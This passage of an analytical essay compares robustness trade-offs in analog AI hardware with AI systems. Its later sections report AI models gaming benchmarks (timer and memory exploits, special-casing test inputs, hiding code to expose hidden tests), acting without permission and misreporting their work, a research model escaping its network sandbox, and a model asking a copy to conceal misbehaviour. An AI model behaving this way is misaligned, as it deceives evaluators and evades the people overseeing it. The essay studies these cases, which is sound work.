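The table shows average accuracy over nine benchmarks. The noise comes from measurements of a real phase-change memory chip, but the models ran in simulation.

| Model | Without chip noise | With chip noise |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Phi-3-mini, after noise-aware training | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 45.5% | 35.7% |
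| Llama-3.2-1B, after noise-aware training | 43.2% | 40.9% |

The robust version of Phi-3-mini scored 1.6 points lower than the original without noise and 4.2 points higher with it. Part of the 1.6-point drop comes from the 8-bit rounding, which wasn't applied to the original model. The robust model's accuracy also varied much less with noise. On a set of school maths problems, its standard deviation across ten random draws of the chip noise was 1.0 points, compared with 8.1 for the original.

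Noise also reduced the share of harmful requests that the original Phi-3-mini refused, from 82% to 73%, while the robust version refused about 81% either way. But the original refused fewer harmless requests under noise too, so it seems to have become less likely to refuse in general.

Testing Hinton's argument would require a model trained for one chip's particular errors, and these results don't include one. If such training could at best restore the original accuracy, it would add at most 3.8 points for Phi-3-mini and 4.6 for Llama. The gain might not last, because the main errors on this chip arise when the weights are written, so rewriting them produces new errors even on the same device.

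Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, reduce the errors without retraining by changing how the chip represents each layer. A large weight makes the errors worse for every weight on the same array, so they spread its value across several weights. For example, a fixed transformation can turn the weights 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, −4, which halves the peak. Digital circuits undo the transformation afterwards. They also subtract the average input beforehand and add its effect back digitally.

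In a simulation of resistive memory with 6-bit converters, the image classifier ViT-B/16 fell from 84.5% to 37.4% without these changes and recovered to 82.9% with them. The 14-billion-parameter language model Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0% and recovered to 72.2%. The method also came close to published results for noise-aware training. On simulated phase-change memory, the image classifier ResNet-50 scored 61.3% unmodified, 73.7% with the method and 74.7% with noise-aware training.

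Some models are harder to protect. Karfakis and Gupta couldn't fully restore small language models. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that training small additions to Llama 3.1 8B raised its score under analog noise from 38.0% to 70.7%, still about 15 points below the digital version. *ABNAT* (2026) improves noise-aware training by also keeping the model's attention (which parts of the input it draws on) close to that of the noise-free version. This raised accuracy under noise by up to 11.3 points and helped even when the noise in use differed from that in training.

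### Drift

A device can also become a different device as it ages. In phase-change memory, conductance falls after programming. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* gives the relation

G(t) = G(t₀)(t/t₀)^(−ν),

where G(t₀) is the conductance at a reference time t₀ and ν sets the speed of the drift. Suppose that ν is 0.05 and t₀ is one second. After a day, the conductance has fallen to 57% of its starting value, but after five days it is still 52%.

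Cells drift at different rates, so the chip can't fully correct for drift by multiplying its outputs by one number. A cell with ν = 0.04 keeps 63% of its conductance after a day, and one with ν = 0.06 keeps 51%, so two weights that started equal then differ by about a quarter.

Karfakis and Gupta simulated chips that were calibrated one second after programming and then left alone for five days. With their transformation, the image classifiers lost at most 1.7 points of accuracy. An older correction method, also calibrated only once, left ResNet-50 with 7.2% accuracy on phase-change memory. Weights that tolerate differences between chips can therefore also tolerate some ageing, whereas a network tuned closely to the chip's initial behaviour might not. The amount of noise can also change over time, and *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) argues that training should allow for this instead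 of assuming a fixed level.

### Projected and measured energy savings

The largest claims about energy are projections, not measurements of finished computers. Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia A100, a graphics chip from 2020, for models that fit entirely on the arrays. Büchel and colleagues cite a projection of up to a thousandfold for some very large models on three-dimensional memory.

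Measurements on real chips tend to cover less than a full system. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes an IBM chip with 34 large arrays of phase-change memory. The experimenters ran a speech network with 45 million weights on five of these chips, using more than 140 million memory devices. But the chip lacks the digital processors and working memory that a product would need, so the energy results leave out what those parts would use. An earlier paper, *Precise neural network computation with imprecise analog devices* (2016), describes training networks around the measured errors of each chip. Based on simulations and a prototype, it estimates at least three times the processing efficiency of digital hardware at the time.

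The rest of the system can use more energy than the analog arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that matrix multiplication takes 90% of a digital system's energy and an analog array does it with a hundredth of the energy. The whole system then uses 0.10 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original energy, so it is about 9 times more efficient, not 100. If converters raise the analog part's energy use to a tenth of what digital multiplication needed, the total is 0.19 and the gain is about 5 times. Ulmann and colleagues warn that converting analog outputs to digital numbers can take more energy and area than the analog computation.

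### What survives when many devices share a design

Most of the projected energy saving comes from multiplying inside the memory instead of moving the weights. Every working chip of the same type can do this, so the saving is portable in the sense used for evolved circuits. Making the weights portable lowers accuracy by a few points and adds a little digital work (less than 1% more operations for Karfakis and Gupta's method).

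Some of the benefit of imprecise hardware survives too. Büchel and colleagues note that the power and area of analog circuits rise exponentially with their precision, so tolerating errors instead of preventing them saves a lot of both. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations, reducing the converters to 4 bits lowered image classifiers' scores by another 2.3 points on average. Networks do lose whatever they could have gained by fitting one device's exact irregularities. In these experiments that gain looks small for chips built to a common design, though it may be larger for disordered materials.

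Sharing weights also spreads the energy used in training across many devices. Büchel and colleagues trained their version of Phi-3-mini on 96 graphics cards for about 230 hours, or roughly 22,000 card-hours. At 300 watts per card, that is about 6,600 kilowatt-hours. If each analog device saves 10 watts in use, a single device would take about 75 years to save that much energy, while a thousand devices running the same weights would take four weeks.

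Hinton's proposal would avoid this overhead if each device could train itself on very little power. But passing a device's knowledge to its successor could bring the overhead back. Büchel and colleagues trained their robust model to imitate the original's outputs, which is also how Hinton suggests teaching a new device. The robust model started with the original's weights and needed less than 1% as much text as the original training. A mortal computer's successor couldn't start from useful weights, so it would probably need far more training.

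## How far the hardware trade-off carries over to AI systems

Writers on AI safety use evolved circuits as early examples of an optimiser finding a solution that nobody expected. They usually call this specification gaming. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list that accepts readers' submissions, defines it as behaviour that meets an objective as written but doesn't achieve what the designer intended. Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* includes evolved circuits that worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, under the name "Goldilocks Electronics". It also describes a simulated robot that was meant to walk smoothly while balancing a ball on its back, but trapped the ball in a leg joint and lurched along as before. Hackaday's article on specification gaming, *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018), also mentions evolved circuits.

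Unlike the robot, Thompson's tone discriminator did its task, at least on its own chip. If Thompson had wanted a product, his score would have left out most of what he wanted, since it didn't cover other chips or temperatures. But he wanted to see what evolution could do with silicon, and for that purpose the circuit was a success. It seems fairer to call the test incomplete than to call it gamed.

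Specification gaming did occur elsewhere in the same field, for example in Bird and Layzell's radio. A commenter in the online discussion *Surprising examples of non-human optimization* makes the same distinction for chips optimised in simulators, saying that some worked only because of simulator bugs, while others were real solutions but not robust enough to use.

A reward hack, in which an AI system scores well without doing the task, corresponds to a measurement artefact, whereas the gain in Thompson's circuit was real but tied to a particular device. Removing an artefact loses no real performance, so when an AI system's score falls under a stricter test, we need to know how much of the old score was real before concluding that robustness reduced performance.

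### GPU programs that beat the test

The closest parallel to evolving circuits on an FPGA is probably using language models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic of neural networks on graphics chips. A search generates programs, runs them on a real chip and rewards speed. Many groups use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each come with a reference program in PyTorch, a standard software library. A new program must give the right outputs on sample inputs, and its speed-up is the reference program's running time divided by its own, so a value below 1 means it is slower.

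In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on this score. A GPU can work through several queues, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. Some of the generated programs moved their work to another stream, so the timer stopped before the work finished. The project's web page, DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1*, reports that 82 of the 250 programs did this in the initial version, which produced an 18-fold overall speed-up. The fix was to make the timer wait for every stream. The paper now reports an average speed-up of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42, though other changes to the system may account for part of the drop.

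Some of the remaining speedups are clearly real. In one task, the reference program multiplies a matrix with N rows and M columns by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. Done in full, this takes N²M multiplications, nearly all of them by zero. The generated program, which runs 64 times faster, multiplies each row by a single number. This takes only NM multiplications and works for any input on any chip.

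Li and colleagues optimised their programs on the A100 GPU and then ran them on four other GPU models. The median speed-up fell from 1.42 to between 1.18 and 1.34. The programs kept roughly 40 to 80% of their typical advantage without retuning, which suggests that most of the gain carries over to other GPUs and a smaller part depends on the device.

Other groups have found different flaws in the tests. Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" in February 2025 and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside testers couldn't confirm them, and that Sakana then admitted its system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's creators at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes programs that compute nothing but pass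 because the test reads the answer from reused memory.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs were all positive, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked for the test input's shape and returned any input of that shape unchanged, for a 374-fold speed-up. The program used a correct method for other shapes, so testing those wouldn't have exposed the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues exposed it by keeping the shape and reversing the signs of the inputs.

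The corrected figures are much lower. They use different kinds of average, so only the change within each row is informative.

| Programs | Speed-up before | Speed-up after | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 18 | 3.12 (mean) | Timer waits for all streams |
| Sakana's later system | 3.13 (mean) | 1.49 (mean) | Exploitable tasks left out |
| Sakana's first released programs | 1.13 (median) | 0.82 (median) | Faulty test repaired |
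| GPT-5.5, one attempt at a time | 1.43 (geometric mean) | 0.88 (geometric mean) | Faster reference and hidden inputs |

The second row comes from Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed the exploitable tasks instead of repairing them, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks.

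Most of the drop in the last row comes from using a faster reference program, not from ruling out cheating. KernelBench had run the reference program with the GPU's fast matrix units switched off, although one setting turns them on. On tasks that chain several operations together, turning them on lowered GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it only to 0.85. A slow reference program exaggerates the gain, much as comparing Thompson's 32 cells with a whole sound processor does. In a lower-precision number format, where the reference uses the fast units by default, GPT-5.5 still achieved a speed-up of 1.63 on these tasks.

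*EvoEngineer* (2025), the source of the third row, also reran Sakana's system with the flaw fixed. The new programs had a median speed-up of 1.10, almost the same as the 1.13 first reported, although only 49 tasks showed any speed-up instead of 63. This comes close to measuring how much speed is lost to robustness, because the search could look for new programs under the better test. Retesting the old programs made the loss look far larger. Similarly, moving Thompson's circuit to another chip didn't show how well a newly evolved circuit could do there.

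### One model with three time horizons

The size of a gain can also depend on how the testers count exploits. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

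| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. They vary so much partly because there are few very long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

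The 11.3-hour figure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. The 270-hour figure counts finding the answer as working it out. The gap between them doesn't show how much capability the model would lose by becoming robust, since all three figures come from the same attempts by the same model. To measure that loss, METR would need to test a version that had learned not to cheat. Different instructions might be enough for a first attempt, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

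### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The best-known argument that the trade-off carries over to AI systems comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a classification problem in which no method can be both highly accurate and robust to adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

In their problem, the right answer y is either 1 or −1. One feature of the input equals y with probability p, say 95%. There are also d weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small. One weak feature alone is almost useless, but averaging all of them cuts the noise's standard deviation to 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right answer 99.9% of the time.

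Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is enough to turn each weak feature from ηy into −ηy, so the averaging method is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, and a method that uses only its sign is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. More generally, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a method with an error rate of δ on unaltered inputs is right at most

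δ × p/(1 − p)

of the time under attack. With p = 95%, a method that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can't be more than 19% accurate under attack.

The weak features resemble the device physics that Thompson's circuit used. They are real and useful in the test condition, but a small change in conditions can reverse their effect. Robustness here loses 99.9 − 95 = 4.9 points, and a better search cannot reduce that loss.

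Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020) that common image datasets don't have this structure. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, any two images from different classes differ by about 0.2 or more in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers in these experiments can usually change each value by only about 0.03. An attacked image therefore stays closer to its original than to any image of another class, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on this data can exist. On this view, most of the lost accuracy comes from training methods that fail to find such a classifier. But the argument covers only images in the dataset, and doesn't show that anyone can find a classifier that also works on new ones.

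Later results partly support the reply. In 2018, Madry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that was 87% accurate on ordinary images and 46% accurate under attack, while ordinary training gave about 95% on ordinary images. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 94% on ordinary images and 74% under stronger attacks. The loss of accuracy on ordinary images was much smaller, but they used far more computing and large numbers of artificial training images.

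*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs for attempts to obtain dangerous information. An early version resisted attack but refused far too many harmless requests. Compared with using no filters, a later version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and using 23.7% more computing. In 2026, Anthropic reported an improved system that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost much less to run. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they concern one kind of attack. But they suggest that once people work on the problem, they can quickly reduce what has to be given up for the same robustness, as engineers did by replacing fixed guardbands with sensors.

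### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up gains in capability because the model was unreliable. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of whether a model does what people want. It sometimes went ahead without permission, tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

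Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain's trade-off is between a model that stays within its limits and one that persists when it meets an obstacle. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks. The same persistence could plausibly help a model finish a task and also lead it to bypass a restriction, much as one physical effect made Thompson's circuit both work and drift with temperature.

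The press reports don't give scores for either side of the trade-off, so we can't work out its size. They also don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, since a different training method might produce a model that keeps trying within its limits and asks for permission when it reaches them. The decision also doesn't mean that users' current models are robust. Mint notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

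OpenAI planned to focus on making later, more capable models safer. A spokesperson said the company would release other models soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. As of 7 October 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have released GPT-6.1 Astra or set a new date.

### Conditions that nobody can list

Thompson could list seven factors that affected his circuit, and an engineer can measure each of them. The operating conditions for GPU programs are nearly as easy to specify. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes that each program should declare the class of inputs for which it works, such as matrices of any size. A program that passes on the benchmark's inputs but fails on others in its declared class is then incorrect. A program that declares only one size may use tricks that work only for that size. The declaration can also cover hardware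 and system software. Wafer, a start-up, describes an AI-written program that passed its checks on one version of the software that runs AMD's GPUs but crashed on the next because it requested more memory than the new version allowed.

Nobody can list all the conditions a general AI system will face. They include whatever people type, the web pages it reads, the tools it can use and the results of its own earlier actions. There is also no obvious way to tell which conditions are similar, since changing one word of a request can change what a model does. Developers can still test a random sample of real requests, just as an engineer can test a circuit on 300 new chips. But the results no longer apply when people find new uses for the system, and they don't cover attackers who search for requests that fail. At a million requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

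An alternative is to restrict what the system can do, whatever it tries. Like a structural constraint on a circuit, this provides a guarantee only if the restriction holds. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work without internet access reached a public chatbot by exploiting a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

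### Shared errors and behaviour that changes under test

Unlike evolved circuits, AI models run on chips that already follow the digital rules, and their weights are digital, so every copy is the same. A developer can also correct every copy at once. But the copies all make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them can't correct those mistakes, just as it couldn't correct the shared errors of three tone discriminators on one warm chip.

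More seriously, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that good behaviour in a controlled environment doesn't show that a highly intelligent AI is safe, because an AI with harmful goals would also behave well there to get released. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, since such an AI would pass them all. The statistics for chips rely on a chip behaving the same way whether or not someone is checking it.

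A system can behave differently under test without intelligence or a plan. *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (2018) describes an experiment with self-copying computer programs, in which a researcher tested each mutant and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Because selection favoured whatever passed the test, the programs evolved to recognise the test environment, hold back their replication there, and replicate quickly elsewhere. An evolved circuit could in principle do the same if something in its input differed between the test and normal use.

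There is some evidence that current models can tell when they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents. METR would be more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It says an ordinary test before release can't determine whether they had, and that checking would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

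The same problem limits how far AI developers can copy Razor, which makes an unreliable energy saving usable by catching signals that arrive late. A programmer can likewise accept code from an unreliable model if testing it takes much less work than writing it. But a late signal can't alter the detector that catches it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol used its submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. The work of checking a model's output therefore has to include protecting the tests.
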